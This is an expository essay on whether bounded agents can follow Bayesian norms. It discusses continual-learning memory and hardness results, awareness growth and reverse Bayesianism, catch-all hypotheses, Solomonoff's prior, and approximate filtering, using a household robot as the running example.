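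Suppose the robot needs one speed that is acceptable on every kind of floor. On tiles, any speed from 20 to 50 centimetres a second will do, and the robot picks 30. It then moves onto carpet, which needs a speed from 40 to 80. If it remembers only the 30, it can't tell whether 45 would be acceptable on tiles. It has to remember the whole range from 20 to 50 to work out that speeds from 40 to 50 suit both floors.

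Knoblauch and colleagues group together values of θ that perform equally well on every possible task. A system has what they call *perfect memory* if it can reconstruct at least one value from every group that its tasks haven't ruled out. They prove that an optimal algorithm must have perfect memory if, for each group, there is a single task that only the values in that group satisfy. They prove the same for cases where it may take several tasks to narrow the choice to one group, provided that the algorithm remembers only values that are still acceptable and never restores one it has dropped.

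Perfect memory in this sense doesn't require keeping the raw data. The robot's perfect memory of acceptable speeds consists of two numbers, however many floors the robot has encountered. These numbers resemble the sufficient statistics of the exponential families. With other models, the set of acceptable values can have such a complicated shape that describing it takes far more memory.

The paper's other main theorem is that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the sets of acceptable values can include all polytopes or all tropical hypersurfaces. A *polytope* is a flat-sided shape, such as a cube, in any number of dimensions. A *tropical hypersurface* is the set of points where at least two of several linear functions tie for the lowest value. The system needs a θ that lies in every task's set, and the proof relies on earlier results about how hard it is to tell whether such sets overlap.

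The part about polytopes looks doubtful. Tiwary's *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes* proves that, for some ways of describing polytopes, deciding whether the intersection of two polytopes differs from a third is NP-complete. But the learning system needs only a single point in the intersection. If each polytope is given as a list of inequalities, joining the lists describes the intersection, as Fukuda (2004) explains in *Is there any efficient algorithm to compute the intersection of two polytopes*. Linear programming can then quickly find a point in the intersection or show that it is empty. The main example in Knoblauch and colleagues' paper, a linear model whose error must stay within a limit on every data point, produces polytopes in this form.

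The part about tropical hypersurfaces has better support. Theobald proved in *On the frontiers of polynomial computations in tropical geometry* that deciding whether tropical hypersurfaces have a point in common is NP-complete if their number can grow, but takes polynomial time if their number is fixed. However, Knoblauch and colleagues argue that neural networks face an NP-hard problem by comparing the networks with polytopes, so their argument is weaker than it appears.

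Later work challenges the claim about hardness more than the claim about memory. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) assumes that all tasks share at least one best solution. Its ideal learner keeps the set of all solutions that are best for every task so far, and chooses from this set when the next task arrives. For linear regression, the learner needs to store only one solution and the directions in which that solution can move without harming any earlier task, and this store never grows.

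Knowing that a solution exists doesn't make it easy to find, so Peng and colleagues' assumption doesn't avoid the NP-hardness, although they think it does. A fast method for finding solutions whenever they exist would also reveal when there are none, because we could run it for its usual time and check the answer. Linear regression is easy because of its simple structure, but Peng and colleagues admit that nobody can yet build their learner for the general case. They agree with Knoblauch and colleagues about memory, because a system that discards part of the set of solutions may discard the only one that suits a later task.

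A shared solution doesn't guarantee a small memory either. In *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) consider k tasks that a single rule fits perfectly, and allow the learner a small error rate, ε, on each. They prove that, for some classes of rules, a learner that goes through the tasks once needs memory that grows in proportion to k. If it can make c passes, the requirement falls from a multiple of k/ε to the same multiple of (k/ε)^(2/c), leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 tasks and 1% error, k/ε is 10,000, and four passes reduce that factor to 100. Going back to earlier tasks is a form of replay, so here a system can use less memory by taking more time.

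None of these results shows that conditionalizing is impossible. With a fixed model and a sufficient statistic, an agent can hold exactly the right posterior without finding a θ that is good enough for every task. The results support Wang indirectly, because a system that can't assume anything about its next task has to preserve every distinction that might matter for it, and for some problems no small summary preserves them all.

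### Does approximation remove the difficulty?

NP-hardness applies to a whole class of problems, including the hardest ones, so we can't use it to predict how long the robot will need for its own network. If that network has 300 statements and a treewidth of 5, the largest table in the calculation has 64 entries, and the robot can compute exact answers in well under half a second. Structured problems like this are common, which is why Bayesian networks work in practice.

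Bayesian calculations that take too long to do exactly can also be intractable to approximate. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) makes this point in response to Bayesians, who often say that an agent can approximate instead. Finding the most probable explanation for some observations is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest. It is even NP-hard to find an explanation with a probability of at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1, so lowering the standard from 0.9 to 0.01 doesn't make the problem tractable in general.

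Approximate algorithms often run fast and give good answers, but Kwisthout and colleagues explain that they succeed only on those problems in the general model that have a helpful structure. They recommend finding out which restrictions make a problem tractable, such as a limit on treewidth, and including them in the model. Exact calculation may then be fast as well. Kwisthout (2015) considers it unclear whether approximating such explanations can be tractable when calculating them exactly is not.

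This advice is harder to follow for an open system, because new evidence can reveal links that raise the treewidth. If the robot discovers that the boiler affects the temperature of forty rooms and cupboards, adding a statement about the boiler raises the treewidth by at most 1. But if it discovers that a fuse blows depending on which of forty appliances are running, the method has to link all forty to one another, and the treewidth becomes at least 40. If the fuse blows when more than five appliances are on, the robot can count them one by one through a chain of intermediate statements, and the treewidth can stay small. If the fuse depends on the appliances in some irregular way, there may be no such shortcut. A designer can rule out that kind of dependence in advance for a parcel sorter, but not for a robot that will work in unfamiliar houses.

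## What happens when something arrives that the distribution has no place for?

An agent with an ordinary die gives each of the six outcomes a probability of 1/6, then learns that a seventh is possible. Michaud thought of this case, and Wang discussed it in their 2025 exchange. It illustrates Wang's claim that a system has to redefine its distribution when new outcomes appear, because there is "no easy way to locally modify the probability distribution".

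The household robot has the same problem with the tortoise. Philosophers and economists call it *awareness growth* when an agent comes to consider a possibility that was not in its proposition space.

### The seventh outcome

For a single die, the arithmetic is easy. If the agent gives the seventh outcome a probability of x and still considers the old faces equally probable, each of them gets (1 − x)/6. With x = 0.07, that is 0.155. The agent can avoid rewriting all six probabilities by storing a weight of 1 for each face and dividing by the total whenever it needs a probability. Adding the seventh outcome then requires only one new weight, w, which makes x equal to w/(6 + w) and leaves the six existing weights unchanged.

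But nothing in the old distribution fixes x. Conditionalizing can't supply it, because the seventh outcome wasn't in the space and so had no prior probability. The principle of indifference gives 1/7. If the agent has rolled the die sixty times without seeing the seventh outcome, though, 1/7 looks far too high, because such a run would then have a probability of only about 1 in 10,000. An agent that learned of the outcome from a stranger's joke should presumably choose a smaller x than one that saw it happen.

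The agent must also decide how the new outcome affects its other beliefs. The probability of "the number is odd" was 1/2. It rises to 1/2 + x/2 if the new face shows a 7, and falls to 1/2 − x/2 if the seventh outcome is the die balancing on an edge. A robot that assigns probabilities to thousands of statements about its house has to make this kind of decision for every statement that a tortoise might affect.

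### Keeping the old ratios

The formula (1 − x)/6 assumes that the old faces stay equally probable relative to one another. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø turned this assumption into a general rule, *reverse Bayesianism*. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state it as follows. If A and B are incompatible statements that the agent already considered possible, then

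P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B),

where P is the distribution before the agent's awareness grows and P⁺ is the one afterwards. They limit the rule to basic statements, which contain no "and", "or" or "not". Without that limit, it would also preserve the ratio between "the die lands on six" and "the die doesn't land on six", which would leave no room for a new outcome.

The rule covers two kinds of awareness growth. In an *expansion*, the new possibility is incompatible with all the old ones, like the seventh outcome. In a *refinement*, the agent draws a distinction within possibilities it already had. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) illustrates both with an example from Richard Bradley, a philosopher who defends the rule. Someone forecasting tomorrow's weather gives 0.4 to "rainy and cold" and 0.1 to "snowy and cold". If it occurs to her that it might be misty instead,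 both numbers can fall, but the first must remain four times the second. If it occurs to her that the weather might be humid or dry, she keeps "rainy and cold" at 0.4 and divides that between a humid and a dry version.

Reverse Bayesianism adds possibilities and scales down the probabilities of the existing ones, making it a natural counterpart to conditionalization, which removes possibilities and scales up the rest in proportion.

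It still doesn't determine x. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, describe this as a key feature of Karni and Vierø's model and add an assumption that narrows the choice of new distribution. A later version of the model, in Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2020), is looser in another respect because discovering a new consequence can rule out states that the person had thought possible.

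### When the ratios should change

A new possibility can favour one old belief over another. In a case that Steele and Stefánsson use against the rule, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, go into your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you.

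For example, suppose you gave 0.8 to an affair and 0.2 to friendship. You now give 0.5 to the party, which friends would plan, and divide the other 0.5 in the old proportions. An affair falls to 0.4, and friendship rises to 0.6, made up of 0.1 without a party and 0.5 with one. The ratio of affair to friendship has correctly changed from 4:1 to 2:3.

Steele and Stefánsson therefore restrict the rule. In the version that Mahtani sets out, the ratio between A and B must stay the same only if the new possibility rules out both, or if supposing it true would leave their ratio unchanged. The party meets neither condition, so the ratio can change.

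Mahtani argues that no restriction of this kind will work in general. In her first example, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Since you think Bob is the only tenant, you also give 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then you realise that there might be another tenant. Under the unrestricted rule, "Bob" and "a tenant" must each keep the same ratio to "the landlord", so they remain equally probable. You therefore have to give zero probability to the singer being the other tenant, even though you have just recognised this as a possibility.

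The restricted rule does better here. The other tenant's singing would rule out both Bob and the landlord, so those two must stay equally probable, but "a tenant" may become more probable than the landlord. If you give the other tenant 0.2, Bob and the landlord get 0.4 each.

Her second example has the same structure. You are about to see someone toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that every such coin has a lion on the tails side. You give 0.5 to heads, 0.5 to tails and 0.5 to "it lands lion up". Then you learn that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. A coin that lands Stonehenge up can't also land heads or lion up, so the restricted rule again keeps the probabilities of those two equal. If you give Stonehenge 0.2, heads falls to 0.4. But learning about another tails design gives you no reason to think heads is less likely, because the coin is still fair.

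| New possibility, at 0.2 | Old probabilities | Restricted rule | Sensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4 |
| Stonehenge | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.4, lion 0.4 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3 |

The two old distributions are identical, and the new possibility has the same logical relation to the old ones in each case. Any rule that uses only this information will get one case wrong, as with the two robots and the study door. You gave "a tenant" 0.5 in the flat by counting the people who might be singing, but you gave tails 0.5 because the coin was fair, and the distribution doesn't record that difference.

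A Bayesian can represent some of that difference in the space. For example, the agent can include a statement about the chance of heads and record that this chance doesn't depend on the engraving. But to be useful here, the record has to cover engravings the agent hasn't thought of. Mahtani similarly thinks the right answer depends on the attitudes an agent is already disposed to have towards statements it is unaware of.

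Other philosophers have tried to rescue a general rule. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) proposes two stages, in which the agent first revises its picture of the possibilities and how they are related, and only then assigns probabilities. He takes Mahtani's cases to show that we need a theory of the revised picture before we can have a rule for the probabilities. That seems right, but it leaves much of the problem to the first stage, where probability theory gives no guidance. Steele and Stefánsson go further and describe awareness growth as replacing the whole possibility space. On their view, the agent's understanding of its old statements changes too, so no clear line separates the beliefs it should keep from those it should revise.

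The usual arguments for Bayesian norms don't settle the matter either. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, finds that the arguments that all support conditionalizing when evidence grows support different rules when awareness grows.

### A hypothesis for everything else

An agent could prepare for surprises by adding a hypothesis that means "none of the above". In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony included such a *catch-all hypothesis* in his account of scientific inference and recommended giving it no numerical probability. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) develops his idea into "open-minded Bayesianism".

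Their main example is a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each with a strip that detects salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five strips come out positive, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one. If she started with equal priors, she now considers a careless kitchen more than three million times as probable as a careful one. But the result is very improbable even for a careless kitchen, and it occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, in which case they would be positive whatever the kitchen did.

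Suppose she had set aside 0.1 for the catch-all at the start and given each type of kitchen 0.45. To update, she needs the probability of five positive strips if the catch-all is true. If that is 0.0001, the probability of a careless kitchen rises to about 0.94. If it is 0.5, the probability of a careless kitchen falls to about 0.003. She has no way to choose between 0.0001 and 0.5 because the catch-all covers every hypothesis she hasn't thought of, which is why Shimony didn't want to give it a number.

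Wenmackers and Romeijn offer two ways to do without these figures. A "vocal" agent uses symbols for them in its calculations. It can't work out the probability of a careless kitchen, but it can compare the probabilities of the two kitchens, because the unknown terms cancel in the ratio. A "silent" agent leaves the catch-all out and treats all its probabilities as conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses it has listed. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend staying silent most of the time and becoming vocal when a new hypothesis comes up.

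When the inspector thinks of the contaminated strips, she gives this hypothesis a share of the catch-all's prior, a step the philosopher John Earman called "shaving off". She keeps the ratio between the old hypotheses the same, then works out how well each hypothesis, including the new one, predicted the five results. If she gives all three equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen and have a probability of about 0.9997. She doesn't need to order a sixth dish, because the old evidence supports a hypothesis she formed after seeing it, a kind of support that ordinary conditionalizing can't express.

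This result depends heavily on the equal priors. If she thinks contaminated strips are rare and gives contamination a prior of 1 in 10,000, its probability after the five results is only about 0.38. Choosing a prior for the new hypothesis means choosing x again, and Wenmackers and Romeijn leave that choice to considerations outside their framework, such as how often strips are known to go bad.

A further limit of Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal for an open system is that the agent's beliefs are conditional on the truth being among its current hypotheses, which they openly accept in exchange for open-mindedness. A robot that has considered only a toy and a shadow must therefore treat the brown object in the doorway as one or the other when deciding whether to brake.

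The inspector also has to remember her evidence, and a total may not be enough, as with the faulty thermometer. If she suspects that only the second packet of strips was contaminated, she needs to know which strip came from which packet.

The remaining limit is that their framework fixes the possible evidence in advance, even though the catch-all leaves room for new explanations of it. A hypothesis is a probability distribution, or a set of them, over that evidence. Each strip comes out positive or negative, and the catch-all contains every other way of assigning probabilities to those results, but it doesn't cover a strip that turns blue. Similarly, it could include the hypothesis that a die is loaded, but not a seventh outcome, unless the designer had included "something else" among the results.

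de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-all statements and argues that orthodox Bayesianism needs no amendment. She treats all awareness growth as refinement, in which an agent learns to distinguish possibilities that it previously lumped together. On this view, the agent with the die always had some probability for "an outcome other than one to six", and the discovery of the seventh outcome only divides it. This avoids any rescaling of the old faces. But the agent must have given that statement a positive probability at the start, and it must still decide how much of this probability belongs to the outcome it has just discovered.

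### Does an open-minded agent still find the truth?

Ordinary Bayesian learning guarantees that if the hypothesis that generates the data has a positive prior probability, the agent's predictions will converge to that hypothesis's predictions with probability 1. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, proved that an agent following Wenmackers and Romeijn lacks this guarantee, even after somebody has proposed the true hypothesis.

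The guarantee survives if only finitely many new hypotheses arrive, because after the last one the agent is an ordinary Bayesian with a fixed list of hypotheses that includes the truth. *Bayesian learning* (de Heide, 2021), the thesis that contains the same work, shows what goes wrong when new hypotheses never stop arriving.

A silent agent is watching a fair coin, and somebody repeatedly proposes a new hypothesis under which the next toss is certain to land heads. The agent may give a new hypothesis any probability, so suppose it always gives 0.6. Each time, it then gives heads a probability of at least 0.6, even though it has had the right hypothesis from the start.

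De Heide shows that limiting the total prior probability available to new hypotheses doesn't prevent this, even though the agent has less and less to give each one. The fair-coin hypothesis gives any exact sequence of twenty tosses a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. Someone who has seen the results can propose a hypothesis that gives that sequence a probability of 1 and makes heads 90% probable on the next toss. Even if the new hypothesis has a prior of only 0.001 and the fair-coin hypothesis has a prior of 0.5, the new one is now about 2,100 times as probable, so the agent expects heads with a probability of about 0.9.

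Later tosses will count against the new hypothesis, but by then someone can tailor another one to the longer sequence. Halving the prior of each new hypothesis doesn't help, because every further toss also halves the probability that the fair-coin hypothesis assigns to the whole sequence. The proposer only has to wait a little longer each time. In de Heide's construction, the agent's predictions never settle on one-half, whatever the results of the tosses.

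She grants that real inquirers would be unlikely to keep accepting new hypotheses once they had one that fitted well. Still, the example matters for a system that invents its own hypotheses, because it can always find one that fits its past data perfectly, and it can't tell from the fit alone whether it has discovered something.

Sterkenburg and de Heide restore the guarantee by changing how a new hypothesis relates to old data. In their "forward-looking" version, the agent treats the new hypothesis as if it had predicted past data exactly as well as the agent did. The hypothesis therefore starts with a probability equal to its prior, and gains probability only by predicting later data better. Together with a limited supply of prior probability, this makes predictions of the next result converge again. De Heide conjectures but does not prove that predictions further ahead also converge.

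With this repair, if the inspector gives contaminated strips a prior of 1/3, their probability stays at 1/3 despite the five positives, so she has to order more dishes. Each further positive multiplies the odds of contaminated strips against a careless kitchen by 5, and after five more, the probability of contaminated strips is above 0.999. She reaches the same conclusion, but only after testing ten dishes.

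This does help a bounded agent, though, because it can add a hypothesis to its current distribution without going back to the old data. The new hypothesis uses the agent's own record of past predictions, so the agent doesn't need that data to work out how well the hypothesis would have done. The robot could adopt a hypothesis about tortoises on Friday without Monday's images, but it would ignore any evidence for a tortoise that those images contained.

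Neither version preserves consistency over time. An open-minded agent's distribution is coherent before and after a new hypothesis arrives, but de Heide points out that the later distribution may not be the one that follows from the earlier distribution and the same evidence. She quotes the Bayesian philosopher Colin Howson, who replied "so what?" to complaints about this kind of inconsistency.

### A number for the unseen

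Statisticians have a way to reserve a definite probability for kinds of thing that nobody has seen yet. The *Chinese restaurant process* takes its name from a picture of customers entering a restaurant with unlimited tables. Each new customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with a probability proportional to a constant, α. If the tables are kinds of outcome and n customers have arrived, the probabilities are

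P(kind k next) = nₖ / (n + α) and P(a new kind next) = α / (n + α),

where nₖ is the number of times kind k has occurred.

Suppose a die has landed on each of its six faces ten times, and α = 1. The next roll shows something new with probability 1/61, and each old face has probability 10/61. The probability of each old face equals (1 − x)/6 with x = 1/61, so the process determines the missing value, x. If a seventh outcome then occurs, it gets a count of 1. On the next roll, it has probability 1/62, another unseen outcome also has probability 1/62, and each old face has probability 10/62. The agent has only conditionalized, and the ratios between the old faces' probabilities haven't changed. Wang's claim that the distribution must be redefined therefore doesn't hold for an agent that starts with a prior of this kind.

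But the designer has to choose α. After sixty rolls, the probability of a new outcome is 1/7 with α = 10 and about 1/600 with α = 0.1. The process also makes the agent certain that an endless series of rolls will show infinitely many different outcomes, because the probabilities α/(n + α) add up to infinity even though new outcomes become rarer. That is a strange belief about a die, though it would be reasonable about words in a language.

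Another weakness is that the probability of something new depends only on n. If the robot has met sixty animals in the garden, each of a different species, then with α = 1 it still gives a probability of only 1/61 that the next animal will be a new species. A version of the process with a second constant, σ, between 0 and 1, corrects this by making the probability of a new kind (α + σK)/(n + α), where K is the number of kinds seen so far. With α = 1 and σ = 0.5, the probability is 31/61 if the sixty animals were all of different species, and 4/61 if they came from only six. Alternatively, the robot could treat α as unknown and learn it from the data.

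Neither change gives the robot any information about the new kind. The process reserves a place for "something I haven't met" but doesn't specify what a tortoise does. In practice, a designer combines it with a prior over features such as size, colour and speed, and each new kind gets its features from that prior. The robot can then start a new category for a small, brown, slow object and expect the next one to be slow too. But it can't add new features to the list, so it can't learn that the animal sleeps in a box from November to March unless sleeping is already one of them.

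### Is there a space with room for everything?

The most direct reply to Wang is that a big enough proposition space would leave nothing out. He lists three forms of this reply in the 2025 exchange. An infinite space might include the unknown outcomes. A sufficiently rich language might describe every possible world, as Carnap proposed in 1950. A designer might also add "virtual nodes" to a Bayesian network, which are unnamed variables that account for whatever the named ones don't explain. Wang rejects all three because he thinks they only make the problem less obvious, but he gives no detailed argument.

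A distribution over infinitely many outcomes can still leave some out. If the agent allows for a die with any whole number on its faces, the outcomes include a 7 but not the die landing on its edge. Virtual nodes are another form of catch-all, and the agent still can't work out what they predict.

Carnap's suggestion is stronger. Michaud objects that a space containing everything leads to paradoxes such as Russell's, because we can always build a larger set out of the members of a given one. This is a good objection to a space of everything, but it doesn't affect a space made up of the sentences of one language. A robot could learn only what some language available to it can express.

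To be able to learn any consistent sentence by conditionalizing, an agent has to give a positive probability to every sentence that doesn't contradict itself. Suppose an algorithm could calculate such probabilities to any precision. We could then test any sentence by running two searches side by side, one for a proof that the sentence is contradictory and one for a calculation precise enough to show that its probability is above zero. One of the searches would always succeed, so we could decide whether any given sentence contradicts itself. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for ordinary first-order logic, the language of "all", "some" and relations between things. So even with unlimited time and memory, no computer can calculate a coherent distribution that gives every consistent sentence of such a language a positive probability.

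Another participant in the exchange, Christopher Hong, suggested starting from raw signals. A camera image always consists of positions and colours at certain times, however novel the scene, so the space of possible images is approximately fixed. Wang agreed about the signals but replied that an agent makes its decisions in terms of patterns, and the space of patterns isn't fixed, just as people keep inventing words with the same English alphabet.

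Wang's comparison can be used to argue against him. Every new English word is a string of existing letters, and a distribution over strings can give "tortoise" a positive probability before anyone has used it. A rule for predicting each letter from the ones before it assigns a probability to every string, so the distribution doesn't have to list them all. A similar rule for a robot's camera would assign a probability to every image the camera could produce.

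The robot would have no belief about tortoises. "There is a tortoise in the hall" corresponds to an enormous and irregular set of images, and until the robot can pick out that set, it can't compute the set's probability or use it to decide whether to brake. The robot has to form the concept, which raises Mahtani's question about how the new statement bears on the old ones. In principle, the distribution over images already contains the answer, since it gives every set of images a probability, so the remaining problem is computing it.

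### Solomonoff's universal prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff took the idea of starting from raw signals as far as it can go. An agent receives a sequence of zeros and ones, which could encode anything a camera records, and must predict the next one. As Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) explain in *Algorithmic probability*, Solomonoff's prior includes every program that could produce the sequence. The probability of a sequence that begins with x is

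M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the shortest-form programs p whose output starts with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count for more, but no program that fits the data has a weight of zero. A hundred ones in a row have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ if they come from a fair coin. Under M they are far more probable, because a very short program prints them.

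The list of programs covers every computable hypothesis, including those that involve chance. Solomonoff proved that if the data come from any computable distribution μ, the expected squared errors of the agent's predictions, summed over the whole infinite sequence, total at most K(μ) × (ln 2)/2, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. If a house could be described in 1,000 bits, the total would be at most 347. The agent's expected squared error would then exceed 0.01, an error of about 0.1, on fewer than 35,000 predictions in its entire life.

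With this prior, nothing computable can ever arrive for which the distribution has no place. A tortoise needs no new hypothesis, since some of the programs already produce images of tortoises. The agent doesn't have to invent a value for x either, because the lengths of the programs determine it. (They depend on the programming language, which someone has to choose. A change of language alters K(μ) by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large.)

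However, no computer can calculate M. Adding up the weights requires knowing which programs ever produce the right output, and no general method can determine this, because some programs run forever and there may be no way to tell whether they will eventually produce it. A computer can only approach the sum from below by running more programs for longer. Hutter and colleagues write that Solomonoff's method would in some sense be the perfect universal predictor, "if only it were computable".

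A cleverer prior can't avoid this. Sterkenburg and de Heide note, citing the philosopher Hilary Putnam among others, that a Bayesian agent can't include every possible truth in its prior even in theory. For any predictor that a computer can run, Putnam constructs a sequence in which each digit is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. A computer can produce this sequence by running the predictor, yet the predictor never gives the correct digit a probability above one-half. Every computable prior therefore fails to learn some computable sequence, and a prior can include every computable hypothesis only if no machine can calculate it.

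A real robot could run a cut-down version with all programs of up to thirty bits, stopping each after a fixed number of steps. That is already about two billion programs, and one that can draw a recognisable tortoise is probably much longer than thirty bits. The robot's list of hypotheses is then finite and fixed, so when the tortoise walks into the hall, the robot needs either a catch-all or a new prior.

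## How well do approximate methods work for an agent that learns while it acts?

Even after the household robot has settled on a list of possibilities, the exact distribution over them may be too large to store or too slow to update. Engineers have long had machines keep an approximate distribution of a fixed size instead and correct it after every observation. The approximation is still coherent, but it differs from the distribution the robot would have reached by conditionalizing, and each update starts from a distribution that already contains the errors of the last one.

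### Replacing the posterior with a simpler one

In *assumed-density filtering*, the designer chooses a simple family of distributions in advance, such as the normal distributions. After each observation, the robot conditionalizes. If the result falls outside the family, the robot replaces it with the closest member. For normal distributions, the closest member is the one with the same mean and variance.

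The thermometer that glitches on 5% of its readings, giving them a noise variance of 100 instead of 1, illustrates the drawback. Suppose the robot's prior has a mean of 20 degrees and a variance of 4, and the first reading is 26. If the reading is good, the temperature is probably about 24.8. If it is a glitch, the temperature is probably still about 20.2. The probability that the reading is good is 0.74, so the exact posterior is a mixture of two bell curves, with a weight of 0.74 on the one centered at 24.8 and 0.26 on the one centered at 20.2.

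The robot replaces this mixture with a single bell curve with a mean of 23.6 and a variance of 5.6, up from 4 because it now has two quite different explanations to choose between. It then gets a second reading of 21. If it had kept the exact posterior, it would now conclude that the first reading was probably a glitch. But it kept only one wide curve centred between the two explanations, so its estimate is too high. It is also too confident, with a variance of 1.03 instead of the correct 1.56.

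| Method | Mean after 26, then 21 | Mean after 21, then 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact conditionalizing | 21.12 | 21.12 |
| Assumed-density filtering | 21.44 | 21.05 |

The order of the readings now matters, although the robot used Bayes' theorem correctly both times. The advantage is that it never has to store more than two numbers.

### Keeping a set of samples

A *particle filter* represents a distribution by a fixed number of samples, called particles. Suppose the tortoise has disappeared under the furniture and the robot keeps four particles, each a possible position. When it hears a faint scratching, it takes three steps:

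1. **Weight.** It gives each particle a weight proportional to the probability of hearing that sound if the tortoise were there.
2. **Resample.** It draws four new particles from the old ones, with replacement, using the weights as probabilities.
3. **Move.** It shifts each new particle at random, in the way a tortoise might walk before the next observation.

If the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the robot effectively has fewer than four samples. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1 / (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.9. When the robot resamples, it draws four new particles. On average, 2.8 of them are copies of the first particle, and each of the others has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of disappearing. About two different positions survive on average.

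Once a position disappears, its probability stays at zero unless another particle moves there. The robot lost the position partly by chance, without strong evidence against it. With 10,000 particles this would rarely matter for one tortoise, but the number of particles needed can grow very quickly with the number of unknown quantities.

Moving the particles restores some variety, and this is valid because the tortoises themselves move. A constant offset in the thermometer doesn't change, so its particles can't be moved in the same way. Copies of a particle for the offset remain identical, and each round of resampling can only reduce the number of different values, until one is left. In a standard repair, the robot proposes a small random change to each copy and accepts or rejects it by a rule that preserves the posterior. But to apply that rule, the robot needs the likelihood of all its past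 readings, so it must keep either a sufficient statistic or the raw data.

### Do the errors pile up?

Boyen and Koller (2013) proved that an approximation that is slightly wrong after one reading need not become useless after a million if the thing being tracked changes at random. Their paper, *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, was first presented in 1998.

They measure error by *relative entropy*. If P is the exact distribution and Q the approximate one, the error is the sum of P(s) × ln(P(s) / Q(s)) over all states s. It is zero when P and Q agree.

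Suppose the tortoise is in either the hall or the garden and has a 10% chance of crossing over each minute. One observer is certain it is in the hall, and another that it is in the garden. A minute later, if neither has looked, the first should give the hall 0.9 and the garden 0.1, and the second should give the reverse. Their distributions now overlap by 0.1 in each place, for a total of 0.2. The *mixing rate*, γ, is the smallest such overlap across all pairs of starting states.

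Boyen and Koller prove that each random step of the process reduces the relative entropy to at most 1 − γ times what it was. Conditionalizing on an observation doesn't increase it on average. If each simplification adds an error of at most ε, the expected total can never exceed

ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε / γ.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.2, the limit is 0.05, however long the robot has been following the tortoise. Old errors fade because old information becomes less relevant to where the tortoise is now.

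The proof requires a finite number of states, with the next state depending only on the current one. The robot also needs the right probabilities for how the tortoise moves and how the sensors respond. The limit applies to the average over possible observations, so an unlikely series of sounds can still produce a large error for a while. And ε has to hold relative to the exact distribution, which the robot doesn't know, although Boyen and Koller give a sufficient condition that the robot can often check.

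Boyen and Koller tested the idea on a model of freeway traffic with ten linked variables. They divided the variables into two groups of five and treated the groups as independent after every step. On a workstation of the time, each approximate update took 0.11 seconds, compared with 1.72 seconds for an exact one, so a robot with half a second to decide could have used only the approximate method. The error averaged 0.0007 in a typical run of 1,000 steps and did not appear to grow.

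The theorem doesn't explain why the error was so small. The mixing rate they could guarantee for this model was only 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the theorem only limits the error to 25 million times ε. The error also depended heavily on the grouping. When they ignored which variables influenced which and used groups of three, three and four, the average error over eight runs was 0.13, compared with 0.0006 for the two groups of five. A designer who knows the system can choose good groups, but an open system may discover connections that make its existing groups unsuitable.

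Within a fixed model, these results count against Wang. A bounded agent can take in one observation at a time, discard it, meet its deadline, and always have a coherent distribution whose expected error stays limited. However, it doesn't give each piece of old evidence exactly the weight it deserves.

### Quantities that never change

The guarantee that covers the wandering tortoise fails for a fixed unknown quantity such as the thermometer's offset. If one observer is certain that the offset is 1 degree and another is certain that it is 2, the passage of time does not bring their beliefs closer. The overlap is zero, so γ is zero and ε/γ sets no limit. After t updates, the argument gives only a limit of t × ε, which keeps growing. The actual error need not grow that fast, because new readings may correct it, but the theorem no longer rules that out.

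Designers sometimes get around this by treating a fixed quantity as if it drifted. For instance, a robot using a Kalman filter to estimate a constant temperature could add 0.2 to the variance of its estimate before every reading. Old errors would then gradually lose their influence, along with old evidence. If the reading errors had variance 1, the variance of the estimate would level off at about 0.36, roughly what three readings would give without the added drift. Without that drift, the variance would fall to about 0.001 after a thousand readings.

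### Neural networks and the posterior as the next prior

The weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine its output, are fixed unknown quantities of this kind. Training changes them step by step to reduce the network's errors on the examples it is given. If all the examples come from a new task, nothing stops these changes from ruining the network's performance on an old one, which is the catastrophic forgetting described earlier.

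The natural Bayesian remedy is to keep a posterior over the weights and use it as the prior for the next task. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting as a loss of consistency in a learner's predictions about its own future observations, and proves that exact Bayesian updating never causes forgetting in this sense. But a network can have billions of weights, too many to compute an exact posterior over them.

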